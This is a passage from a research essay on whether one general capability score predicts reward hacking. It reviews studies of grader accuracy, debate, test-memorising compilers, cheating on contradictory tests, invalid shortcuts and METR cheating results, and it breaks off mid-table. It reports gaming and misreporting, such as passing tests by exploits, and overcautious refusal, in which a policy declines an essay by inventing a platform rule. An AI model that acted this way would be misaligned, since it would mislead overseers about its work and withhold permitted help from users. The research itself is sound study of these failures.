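To test the last hypothesis, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. With decision-tree methods, the average did better than the three factors, though these methods also fitted the economic scores less well. With linear methods, three factors also did better on seven of the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specific to economic tasks. With 96 configurations,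 a second factor must be large to pass parallel analysis, but a small one can still improve predictions.

When Zhu used the plain average to predict a model's hidden score, the typical error was 0.47 standard deviations. An estimated policy–grader gap contains two such errors, and if they are independent, the typical error in the gap is 0.47 × √2 = 0.67. If the average puts the policy half a standard deviation ahead of the grader on some economic task, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the grader is actually ahead in about 23% of such cases. Models from the same family may err in the same direction, which would make the estimate of the gap more accurate.

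### Measurement error in the score

The method used to build a general score can add error of its own. Kearns explains this in terms of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures the intended ability. Benchmarks have quirks, such as an unusual answer format, that affect scores without reflecting ability. Factor analysis represents the table of scores as B = LF + E, where F holds the models' abilities, L the loadings, and E the errors specific to each benchmark. Principal component analysis represents it as B = WT, with weights W and components T, and has no error term. When researchers keep only the top few components as measures of ability, those measures include some of the error. A policy that knows a benchmark's answer format would then look more capable than it is.

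Kearns tested whether this matters by hiding one of the 19 subtasks at a time, fitting predictions on the weakest 80% of scores, and then predicting the strongest 20%. A factor model that also included parameter count had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant. Parameter count alone had an error of 3.56 and did worse than both on every subtask. The experiment therefore gives clear evidence against using size as the general score, but the case against principal components rests more on theory.

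### MMLU and Arena ratings as general scores

Krakauer estimates that the best MMLU scores level off at about 94%, and two models near that ceiling will have nearly the same score whatever their other differences. This limits MMLU as a single benchmark, although it looks like a good choice because it has the highest loading on the first component in Krakauer's analysis, by a small margin. Scores also rise by about 9 points a year on MMLU and 34 on MATH, so on those trends a policy released a year after its grader would lead it by about 9 points on MMLU and 34 on MATH.

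Some skills stop improving while general ability keeps rising. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models' scores on a capability index with how well they could convey 1,270 criteria for judging texts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. One model labeled texts by a criterion, a second inferred the criterion from the labels, and the test was whether the inferred version gave the same labels. For 884 criteria, success was still rising with the index among the strongest models. For 321 it had leveled off at a satisfactory level, and for 65 it had leveled off below that. Those 65 all concerned humor, news homepages, peer review or creative writing. GPT-5.6, which scored far above the other models on the index, didn't get past the plateau on any of them. A higher general score would therefore do little to help a grader apply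 one of these criteria.

Arena ratings have a different weakness, because they come from votes rather than from checking answers against a key. A visitor who can't follow a proof has to judge it by how clear and confident it looks, so the rating mixes correctness with appeal. Krakauer consulted the Arena but didn't use it as a main source, because its protocol differs from that of standard benchmarks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that a rating difference has a definite meaning only as a chance of winning. Two equal steps in rating can raise a model's chance of beating another on a mathematics test from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, but the two gains in mathematical ability aren't necessarily equal.

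The rating also depends on what visitors ask. Suppose a policy wins 70% of votes against its grader on coding questions and 40% on everything else. If 20% of the questions are about code, it wins 46% of all votes and is rated about 28 points behind. If half are about code, it wins 55% and is rated about 35 points ahead. The mix of questions changes the sign of the scalar gap even though both models stay the same.

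Developers can distort the ratings too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), which Kearns cites, showed that selective reporting of commercial models' results had distorted comparisons on the Arena. Choosing which results to publish can raise a rating even if every result is honest. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, each with a random rating error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and publishes only the highest rating. On average, that rating will be about 15 points too high. If the grader's developer tested only one version, the gap between the two models will look about 15 points wider than it is.

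### Equal averages, opposite strengths

The invented mathematics and coding tests show what can go wrong even without problems with votes, ceilings or measurement error. A policy and a grader might both come from the original population, in which the first component accounts for 90% of the variance.

| | Mathematics | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 75% | 65% | 70% |
| Grader | 65% | 75% | 70% |
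| Policy minus grader | +10 | −10 | 0 |

The grader gets 35 in 100 mathematics problems wrong and the policy gets 25 wrong, while in code the policy gets 35 wrong and the grader 25. If a grader's weakness in a subject makes hacking more likely, training the policy on mathematics is riskier than training it on code. The scalar claim predicts the same course of hacking in both cases, because the scalar gap is zero.

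Each model in this pair leans by 5 points, which is one standard deviation in that population. If the leans are normally distributed, about 16% of pairs with equal averages will differ by at least 10 points in mathematics. The general component is the average, so it can't distinguish between the two models in any of these pairs.

Measuring the gap separately in mathematics and code would fix this example, but those subjects may still be too broad. GSM8K and MATH are both mathematics benchmarks, but they fall on opposite sides of Krakauer's second component, with GSM8K closer to the programming problems of HumanEval. If that split is real, a grader's score on school arithmetic could be a poor guide to its skill at competition problems, and a grader and a policy with the same overall mathematics score could still differ in that skill.

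## Solving a task, judging it and giving a reward that survives training

A developer could avoid the trouble with averages by testing the policy and the grader on the problems used in training. The gap would then be the difference in their solving accuracy, the share of those problems that each model answers correctly. But a grader has to judge the policy's answers, so its judging accuracy, or how well it tells right answers from wrong ones, matters more. Researchers usually measure this on a fixed set of answers before training and call the result static accuracy. The developer ultimately wants a grader whose scores produce a good policy. A grader's reward value is the quality, by the gold standard, of the policy trained on its scores.

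A single score can represent all three abilities only if better solvers are also better judges, and better judges also give rewards that hold up better in training.

Solving and judging accuracy are hard to compare directly, because judging is easier to guess. If a policy gets 70 of 100 answers right, a grader that accepts everything is correct 70% of the time without any skill. Two other measures expose such a grader. Macro-F1 scores the grader separately on right and wrong answers, each time combining how many it finds with how often its verdict is correct, and averages the two. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, uses all four possible outcomes:

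MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP counts right answers that the grader accepts, TN wrong answers that it rejects, FP wrong answers that it accepts, and FN right answers that it rejects. A perfect grader has an MCC of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Here are three invented graders judging 100 answers, of which 70 are right:

| Grader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
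|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70% | 0.41 | 0 |
| Careful | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 81% | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Lenient | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 74% | 0.58 | 0.29 |

The lenient grader's accuracy is only 7 points below the careful one's, but its MCC is little more than half as high because it accepts most of the wrong answers.

### Where checking is easier than solving

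Many people would object that a grader can be weaker than its policy, because checking is often easier than solving. Someone who can't complete a sudoku can still check a finished grid. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) provides evidence for this, using 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new one. The stronger model in each pairing solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but was right 76% to 91% of the time when judging proposed answers.

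The models were judging their own answers, so if they had accepted every answer, their judging accuracy would have been about the same as their solve rate. The improvement therefore means that they caught some of their own mistakes. For instance, if a model solves 70% of problems, accepts all its right answers and judges with 85% accuracy, it must reject 15 of every 30 wrong answers. That is useful, but the other half would still earn a reward.

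Within one model family, the better solver was also the better judge. When Elasky and colleagues replaced a grader that solved 65% of the programming problems (Qwen3.5-35B) with a larger one that solved 74% (Qwen3.5-122B), macro-F1 on the same answers rose from 0.66 to 0.80. But a shorter grading prompt alone raised the smaller grader's macro-F1 to 0.75, more than half of that gain.

The pattern is less consistent across model families. Although gpt-oss-20B solved only 59% of the problems, its macro-F1 as a grader was 0.79 with the original prompt, compared with 0.66 for Qwen3.5-35B. With the shorter prompt, gpt-oss-20B fell to 0.72 and Qwen3.5-35B rose to 0.75. The comparison is imperfect because the two graders judged answers from different models, and some of the drop for gpt-oss-20B may come from badly formatted verdicts. Still, the prompt changed which grader scored higher, and a gap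 in solving accuracy does not account for the prompt.

Elasky and colleagues also tested whether a critic helps a weaker grader. In their version of debate, the stronger model proposes an answer and a second copy of that model agrees or disagrees. They compared this with a procedure in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Grader | Proposer's lead in solving accuracy | Change in grader's macro-F1 from debate |
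|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 8.5 points | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 8.7 points | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 13.2 points | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.7 points | +15.7 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 points | +14.0 points |

The top two pairings have almost the same gap in solving accuracy, but debate helped one a great deal and gave the other only 1.4 points, which is within the noise. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was a better judge than the grader alone, and when the grader checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the size of the gain depends on the prompt. With the shorter prompt, the first pairing gained only 7.3 points.

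The table also shows that a model can, with help, judge a task it can't solve. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles, but when it was given the critic's opinion, its macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's.

Checking has the largest advantage over solving when a single counterexample is enough to reject a solution, such as an input that makes a program fail or an example grid that a proposed rule gets wrong. The advantage is much smaller in mathematics when the grader has to decide whether the final answer is right. Kenton and colleagues point out that a flawed solution can still end in the right number, so a grader that finds a flaw may have to work out the answer for itself.

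One of their examples concerns a secretary who always types the top letter in a pile. During the day the boss puts letters 1 to 9 on top of the pile, in that order, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible orders for the typing after lunch. The policy counted 2⁷ = 128 orders, because each of letters 1 to 7 is either typed or still in the pile, and it assumed that letter 9 comes next. The grader retraced these steps and accepted the answer. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the remaining letters are done. If k of the first seven letters are left, there are k + 2 orders instead of one, and the total is 704. Each step of the policy's solution is easy to follow, but the solution leaves out cases, and finding them takes about as much understanding as solving the problem.

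Elasky and colleagues saw the same thing in trial debates on mathematics problems. In one debate the critic called a wrong final answer "logically sound", and in another it approved a solution with the right final number even though nobody had justified the key step. They therefore left such problems out of their main experiments. Fiction is even further from the sudoku case, because no single check can settle which of two stories is better.

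A grader may skip checking even when it is easy. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B and found that it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of them when there was no critic, but in 16% to 31% after a critic had given an opinion.

### Judging accuracy during training

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured solving, judging and reward value in one experiment. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The grader was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The grader voted eight times on whether each final answer was right, and the reward was the share of votes in favor.

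When the grader had to solve the problems itself, it got 65.64% right on the training half and 66.70% on the validation half, which the policy never trained on. The policy soon overtook it and peaked at 72.6% on the validation problems, about 6 points above the grader. After that, the policy's accuracy fell while the scores the grader gave it kept rising. The gap in solving accuracy therefore narrowed as the hacking got worse, which would have wrongly reassured a developer who was watching it.

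Measuring the policy by how well it could perform after training would require a training run with correct labels, and a developer who had those labels would not need the grader. Kenton and colleagues did such a run, rewarding the same starting policy for matching the reference answers, and it reached 77.3%, 10.6 points above the grader.

The grader's MCC declined steadily over the run as the policy learned habits that win votes. The careful and the lenient grader in the invented example could be one model at two points in such a run. The grader's written evaluations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Its static accuracy at the start was measured on the kind of answers that the policy soon stopped writing.

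Debate improved the outcome with the same two models. In debate, the policy also plays a critic, which argues against each solution in at most 50 to 150 words before the grader votes. If the solver's reward is r, the critic's is 1 − r. The grader's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the policy's accuracy held up after its peak. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with true labels, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two baselines.

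These figures pool three runs without a critic and four runs with a critic, while the figure for true labels comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues treated several answers to the same problem as independent, which they say makes the comparison look more certain than it is. The 2-point rise is therefore less certain than the finding that accuracy stopped collapsing.

Other changes to the procedure made things worse. When the grader had to pick the better of two solutions, the policy hacked it faster. When the policy had to write its solution in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and fell sooner. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate simply by writing at length. All of these runs paired the same starting policy with the same grader, so the gap between policy and grader is the same on any general capability score. The reward's value for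 training therefore depended on both the grader and the procedure.

### The grader's reasoning budget

Kenton and colleagues weakened a grader by switching off its reasoning and cutting its replies short, and the policy hacked the weakened version faster. A gap calculated from the models' names or parameter counts would be the same for both versions, because they are the same model.

Extra rounds of debate made up for part of the loss. The weakened grader's MCC held up best when the policy could answer the critic with a rebuttal, less well with only a critic, and worst with neither. With the rebuttal, the policy's validation accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the full-strength grader and a critic. The MCC started lower than in that earlier run but declined at a similar rate, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline, which a static test doesn't measure, may matter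 more than the level.

A policy can also judge an answer well and still fail to correct the reward its grader gives. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on a fixed set of solutions, with rewards based on the true labels. When they rewarded it for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well on new problems. When they rewarded it for leading the grader to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the grader's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the grader rarely changed its initial assessment.

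### More accurate graders that train worse policies

Raychev and colleagues tested whether developers can choose a grader for training in creative writing by picking the one with the highest static accuracy. Their graders were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Answer-only graders name the better of two stories immediately, while reasoning graders write an analysis first. Both types learned from the verdicts of the gold standard, the 32-billion-parameter model trained on readers' votes. At every size, the reasoning graders agreed with the gold standard more often than the answer-only graders.

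Each grader then trained a policy. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the grader picked one, and the algorithm made similar stories more likely. The gold standard compared stories from different stages of every run, which gave each stage an Elo rating. In seven of eight matched settings, the answer-only grader produced the policy with the higher peak rating. The exception was the smallest policy, with 0.6 billion parameters, where the reasoning grader led by 35 points. The answer-only grader's average lead over all eight settings was 126 points, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. Its lead was clearly above zero in five settings, but that calculation doesn't account for variation between training runs.

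One of the runs with a reasoning grader shows the familiar pattern of hacking. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own grader rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating by the gold standard fell from 803 to 501. (The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable.)

Raychev and colleagues also varied the sizes of the policy and the grader. With a policy of 4 billion parameters, answer-only graders of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to peak ratings of 1488, 1549 and 1719, so increasing the grader's size still helped once it was larger than the policy. Among the reasoning graders, the 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one, with 1507 against 1451.

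With the grader fixed at 4 billion parameters, the effect of policy size depended on the type of grader. Under the reasoning grader, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the 460 steps, the 4-billion policy around step 320, and the 8-billion policy around step 130, as the popular claim predicts. Under the answer-only grader, the 8-billion policy was still near its best at step 450, although the size gap was the same. The reasoning grader, which failed early, had the higher static accuracy.

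Why would a more accurate grader train a worse policy? Raychev and colleagues offer a partial explanation from the mathematics of their training algorithm. Let Δ be how much more the policy has come to favor the better story of a pair, relative to a reference copy of the policy. If the grader picks the better story, the loss that the algorithm tries to reduce is −log σ(βΔ), and if it picks the worse one, the loss is −log σ(−βΔ). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β is a constant. The gradient of the loss tells the algorithm how to change the policy's parameters, and the gradients for the two verdicts differ by

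β∇Δ

This quantity varies from pair to pair, so a mistake on one pair can move the policy much further than a mistake on another. Two graders with the same error rate can therefore push a policy in different directions. Static accuracy counts all mistakes equally and is measured on human-written stories, not on the stories the policy writes during training. Raychev and colleagues didn't save the data needed to check whether this explains their results.

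They also caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The answer-only graders learned by supervised training on the correct verdicts, while the reasoning graders learned by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct verdicts, so either the format or the training method could explain the difference. One smaller experiment avoids this confound by comparing versions of a single reasoning grader saved at different points in its training. The version that agreed with the gold standard 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. This is only one comparison, but its result is in the same direction.

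The gold standard is a weaker point because it was an answer-only model from the same family as the graders, so it may share preferences with the answer-only graders that human readers don't have. Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger model compare the best stories from two of the settings, and it chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases. In one setting the answer-only side won 17 of 40, although its 135-point lead implies about 27 wins. In the other it won 25 of 40, although its 269-point lead implies about 33. The sample is small and the second judge also belongs to the Qwen3 family, but the ranking of the two types of grader evidently depends on which model judges the stories.

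### Reasoning graders and a gold standard that fails

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the opposite ranking. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large reasoning model, as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 graders to imitate its scores from 0 to 9 on answers to a wide range of requests. They then trained three policies against each grader for up to 1,200 steps. The table shows each grader's static agreement with the gold standard, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, and how the policies trained against that grader performed according to the gold standard.

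| Grader | How it learned | Static agreement | Policies' scores from the gold standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, reasoning | gold standard's written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 85.94 | kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning | gold standard's written reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 89.34 | kept rising |
| 4 billion, reasoning | reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | hacking |
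| 8 billion, reasoning | reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | hacking |
| 14 billion, no reasoning | gold standard's scores | 87.82 | hacking |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with grading criteria | gold standard's scores and criteria for each request | 89.72 | hacking |

The policies hacked even the grader with the highest agreement in the table, 89.72. Two reasoning graders of 4 billion parameters differed by less than one point in agreement, but only one produced policies with steadily rising scores. Static accuracy still had some value, since larger graders without reasoning delayed the hacking and gave higher peaks, but all of them failed by the end.

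Liu and colleagues also varied how long the 8-billion-parameter grader reasoned. Its agreement was 79.88 when it used an average of 43 tokens (word fragments), 85.99 with 200 tokens, and 89.34 with 982 tokens. Policies hacked the grader most severely when its reasoning was shortest, and only the longest reasoning led to consistently high scores. This supports Kenton and colleagues' finding that a grader's strength depends on its reasoning budget as well as its weights.

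Reasoning helped graders in one study and hurt them in another, probably in part because the graders were trained differently. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning graders only with rewards for correct verdicts. Graders trained that way also failed in the study by Liu and colleagues, but those trained to imitate the gold standard's own reasoning succeeded. In each study, the better type of grader also worked the way the gold standard did, since one gold standard answers directly and the other reasons first. Reward value may therefore partly measure resemblance to the gold standard. The studies also differ in subject matter and training algorithms, so neither shows whether reasoning graders are better in general.

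Developers would like to know a reward's value without a full training run. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) aims to predict which of a grader's flaws a policy will exploit, so that developers can screen graders before reinforcement learning. Wang instead varies the policy and the grader separately to see whether judging accuracy or the policy–grader gap better predicts hacking.

Liu and colleagues also found a problem with the successes in their table when they read the answers of a high-scoring policy. It had learned to refuse requests by citing a rule it had made up. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on personal habits, it replied that platform policy forbids writing text, and the gold standard scored this answer 9 out of 9. Changing the gold standard's instructions, in some cases to target this pattern, didn't fix the problem. The same policy won about 90% of comparisons against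 Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy had 8 billion parameters and its grader 4 billion. The policy fooled both the gold standard and GPT-4.1, much stronger models that it had never trained against.

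## Skill at exploiting a grader, as distinct from skill at the task

The policy that learned to refuse requests by citing a made-up rule gained exploit skill, the ability to get wrong or poor work accepted by a particular grader, but did not get better at answering requests. The claim that a single capability score can define the policy–grader gap holds only if exploit skill rises and falls with general ability.

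The definition includes the grader because a trick that fools one grader may not fool another. *HARVE* (2026) reports a test of eight reward models, which are graders that give each answer a number, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Each had to score a good answer above one that only looked better. Their average success rates ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, but every grader had weaknesses. When the bad answers left out expressions of doubt, one 3-billion-parameter grader preferred the good answer only 21% of the time. The 20-billion-parameter grader did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of bad answer, so size alone does not make a grader hard to fool.

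### Incompetence, habit and targeting

A wrong answer can get past a grader without any skill at exploiting it. A programmer who forgets about leap years out of incompetence will still pass a test suite that doesn't check for them.

Training can also make a phrase or format more common in a policy's outputs because it happens to score well with the grader. This doesn't require the policy to understand the grader.

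In targeting, the policy works out during the task what the grader checks, and aims at that instead of at the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step computing tasks and recorded every exploit. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale, which usually presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. Reading the reasoning is not a reliable test for targeting, because it would miss the other 28% and because written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision.

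A better test compares the policy before and after it trains against the grader. It also varies the information the trained policy has about the grader, for instance by hiding the tests, without training it further.

| Source of the accepted wrong work | Before and after training | When the policy learns that the grader has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | already present before training | stays the same |
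| Habit | rare before, common after | stays the same, even where it no longer earns anything |
| Targeting | may be present before, and training can increase it | drops or changes form at once |

Hiding the tests also removes information that an honest programmer would use, so the experimenter has to check how much ordinary performance suffers. A habit that appears only when something in the prompt triggers it will look like targeting. Targeting may also well turn into a habit if it earns reward for long enough.

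Honest mistakes, habits and targeting of the grader should respond differently to general ability. A policy makes fewer honest mistakes as it improves. Its habits depend on the reward and the length of training. Targeting the grader requires some ability, but also an opportunity and a willingness to use it. A single measure of the gap that adds the three together can therefore rise or fall with general ability, depending on which one dominates.

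### What the gap in *SpecBench* measures

*SpecBench* consists of 30 programming tasks, from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agent works from a written description and a set of visible tests, which check each feature separately. Hidden tests then check whether the features work together. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining two tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a hidden test may need both in a single query. The hidden tests add no requirement that the description lacks. In symbols, the gap in pass rates is

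Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

The gap grew with code size. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase. The fit is loose, with code size accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

The formula explains why the gap shrank as models' MMLU scores rose. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so s_visible is close to 1 and the gap is approximately 1 − s_hidden, the failure rate on the hidden tests.

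Three of the programs show how different the causes of a gap can be.

| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler that had memorized the visible tests | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Database whose features worked only separately | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| C compiler built with human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

The first compiler is a deliberate exploit. An earlier attempt in the same run was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the memorizing version because it scored higher on the visible tests. The database, by contrast, is ordinary bad engineering. The agent wrote each feature separately and never built the shared parts that would let them work together.

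The supervised compiler is the clearest case of a gap that doesn't measure the model's skill at exploiting tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under continuous human supervision, using a different test suite, so the model had no chance to exploit the visible tests of *SpecBench*. The compiler still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost all of it because it accepted invalid programs. This was a real defect, but the developers' tests contained only valid programs and so could not catch it.

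A manual review of the agents' programs found that deliberate exploits were rare and failures to combine features were much more common, especially among weaker models. A gap of zero doesn't imply honest work, because a program that fails every test also has no gap.

Giving agents better visible tests helps separate inability from missing information. When the visible suite for the database included combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agents had been able to do better but had lacked a reason to. The same change increased the gap by 25 points on the C compiler, which was beyond the agents' ability even with more tests.

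### Benchmarks where stronger models exploit more

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating separately from incompetence. They altered the tests for programming tasks from two existing benchmarks to contradict the task descriptions, and told the models to follow the descriptions. A model could therefore pass only by violating the description. A model that writes bad code fails the tests, so its cheating rate stays at zero.

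The more capable of the eight models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest, passed 76% of the impossible tasks in a set based on repairs to real software projects. But newer, more capable Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The rate also depends heavily on the kind of task. GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time on contest problems altered in the same way.

Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero and also lowered the models' scores on the original tasks. By the two-part test, the drop in cheating points to targeting, since the models were responding to the particular tests they could see.

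*SpecBench* and *ImpossibleBench* find opposite relationships between capability and hacking, partly because both hacking scores also depend on ability at the task. *SpecBench* counts a badly written program as hacking, so weak models look worst. *ImpossibleBench* gives a model that can't find a way past the tests the same zero as a model that refuses to cheat, so weak models look honest.

Thaman records task success and exploits separately, so a single run can count as both a success and an exploit. If general ability determined exploitation, the two measures would rise and fall together.

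| Model | Task success | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |

Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploit rate is about 0.26, so success accounts for roughly 7% of the variation in exploit rates. With so few models, this correlation is not distinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 differ by less than one point in success but by almost 12 points in exploit rate. The direction of the relationship also depends on the developer. Among the five OpenAI models, the most successful had the highest exploit rate and the least successful had the lowest, while the two most successful Anthropic models never exploited the grader on the standard tasks.

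The sign can also change within a single data set. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,528 solutions to difficult science and mathematics problems for invalid shortcuts. A typical shortcut is to guess an answer and check that it fits some of the conditions, without showing that it is the only one that does. The grader checked only the final answer, so it gave full credit to shortcuts that reached the correct one. The table below compares the weakest and the most accurate of the eleven models, and its middle two rows are derived from the published rates.

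| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that used an invalid shortcut | 60.4% | 22.0% |
| Shortcuts that earned credit | about 7% | about 46% |
| Points of accuracy gained from shortcuts | 4.4 | 10.1 |
| Share of credited answers that came from shortcuts | 44.1% | 21.0% |

The weaker model took shortcuts nearly three times as often, but the stronger one gained more than twice as many undeserved points from them. Hacking therefore appears to fall with ability when measured by attempts and to rise when measured by points gained. Exploit skill, meaning the ability to get poor work accepted, is closer to the points gained.

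These rates have considerable error. Ren and colleagues used a panel of models to detect shortcuts and compared its judgments with those of PhD-level experts. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the valid solutions.

### Exploitation that changes while ability stays the same

The wording of a prompt can change how often a model exploits a grader without a detectable change in its performance on the task, which would be hard to do if exploit skill were just another result of general ability. On the contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a stricter one that told it to stop and report any flawed test. Zhong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the prompts in performance on the original problems. On the software repairs, letting models stop and ask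 for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

These experiments change a model's willingness to hack, not its ability. GPT-5 presumably still knew how to pass the tests when its rate was 1%. But a forecast of hacking has to include willingness too, and no general score measures it.

Training has a more lasting effect on exploitation. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same pretrained model, but V3 then learned mainly from example answers and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. Thaman measured exploit rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, while their task success rates were closer, at 77.8% and 81.2%. All of the training after the shared start differed, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause, and *EvalSafetyGap* calls the comparison suggestive. Still, it is hard to attribute a 23-fold difference in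 exploit rate to a 3.4-point difference in task success.

Training on examples of cheating can also make a model cheat more later. *SpecBench* cites a 2026 study called Countdown-Code, in which cheating in 1% of the fine-tuning examples led to severe hacking once reinforcement learning began. Thaman cites a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues in which models trained on harmless, low-stakes hacks went on to hack in new settings. Cheating in 1% of the examples should have little effect on a model's general ability, so its MMLU score before reinforcement learning would be unlikely to show that it had become more prone to hacking.

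Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained one small policy against several flawed graders in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, which shows how habits form. The policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, had to name the features of a request that explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked it. The program had only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers could compute the true reasons exactly. The true score combined precision (the share of named features that mattered) with recall (the share of a complete reason that the policy named).

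The policy began each run with a true score of 0.731 and trained for 150 steps.

| What the grader rewarded | Grader's score at the end | True score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| the true score itself | same as the true score | 0.871 |
| naming enough features to settle the decision | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| recall only | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| the right verdict, whatever the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The graders that rewarded sufficiency or recall never penalized extra features, so the policy learned to name more of them. One late explanation named eight features when three settled the decision. If those three were the only true reason, precision was 3/8, recall was 1, and the true score was 2 × 0.375 × 1 / (0.375 + 1) = 0.55, but the sufficiency grader had no basis for a deduction. By contrast, the grader that checked only the verdict gave almost every answer full marks, so the algorithm had nothing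 to compare and the policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

Naming too many features requires no cleverness, and the policy's real skill at the task declined while its score rose. The behavior also counts as a habit under the two-part test, to the extent that Arunkumar and colleagues applied it, because it appeared during training and carried over to 14 real access-control policies. They repeated the sufficiency experiment in ten more runs with other models and settings. The true score fell in all ten, but by very different amounts, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The policies were all small, and the task was unusual.

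Wen and colleagues showed in 2024 that training on human ratings can also teach a model to write convincing but flawed answers. Kenton and colleagues later replaced the human raters with a model and tracked the change throughout training. By 60% of the way through, almost all of the policy's answers contained remarks impersonating the judge, and the policy kept writing them while its accuracy declined.

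A critic stopped this trick, but when Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge, the policy in its role as critic began to invent quotations and falsely accuse the solver of errors. The same policy at the same stage of training therefore exploited the judge in different ways depending on its role.

### Exploits inside the general score

A general score also comes from a grader, usually an answer key or a set of tests. If a policy exploits that grader, the policy's general score will be too high, and so will any gap calculated from it.

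In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a 50% time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. The time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

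| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
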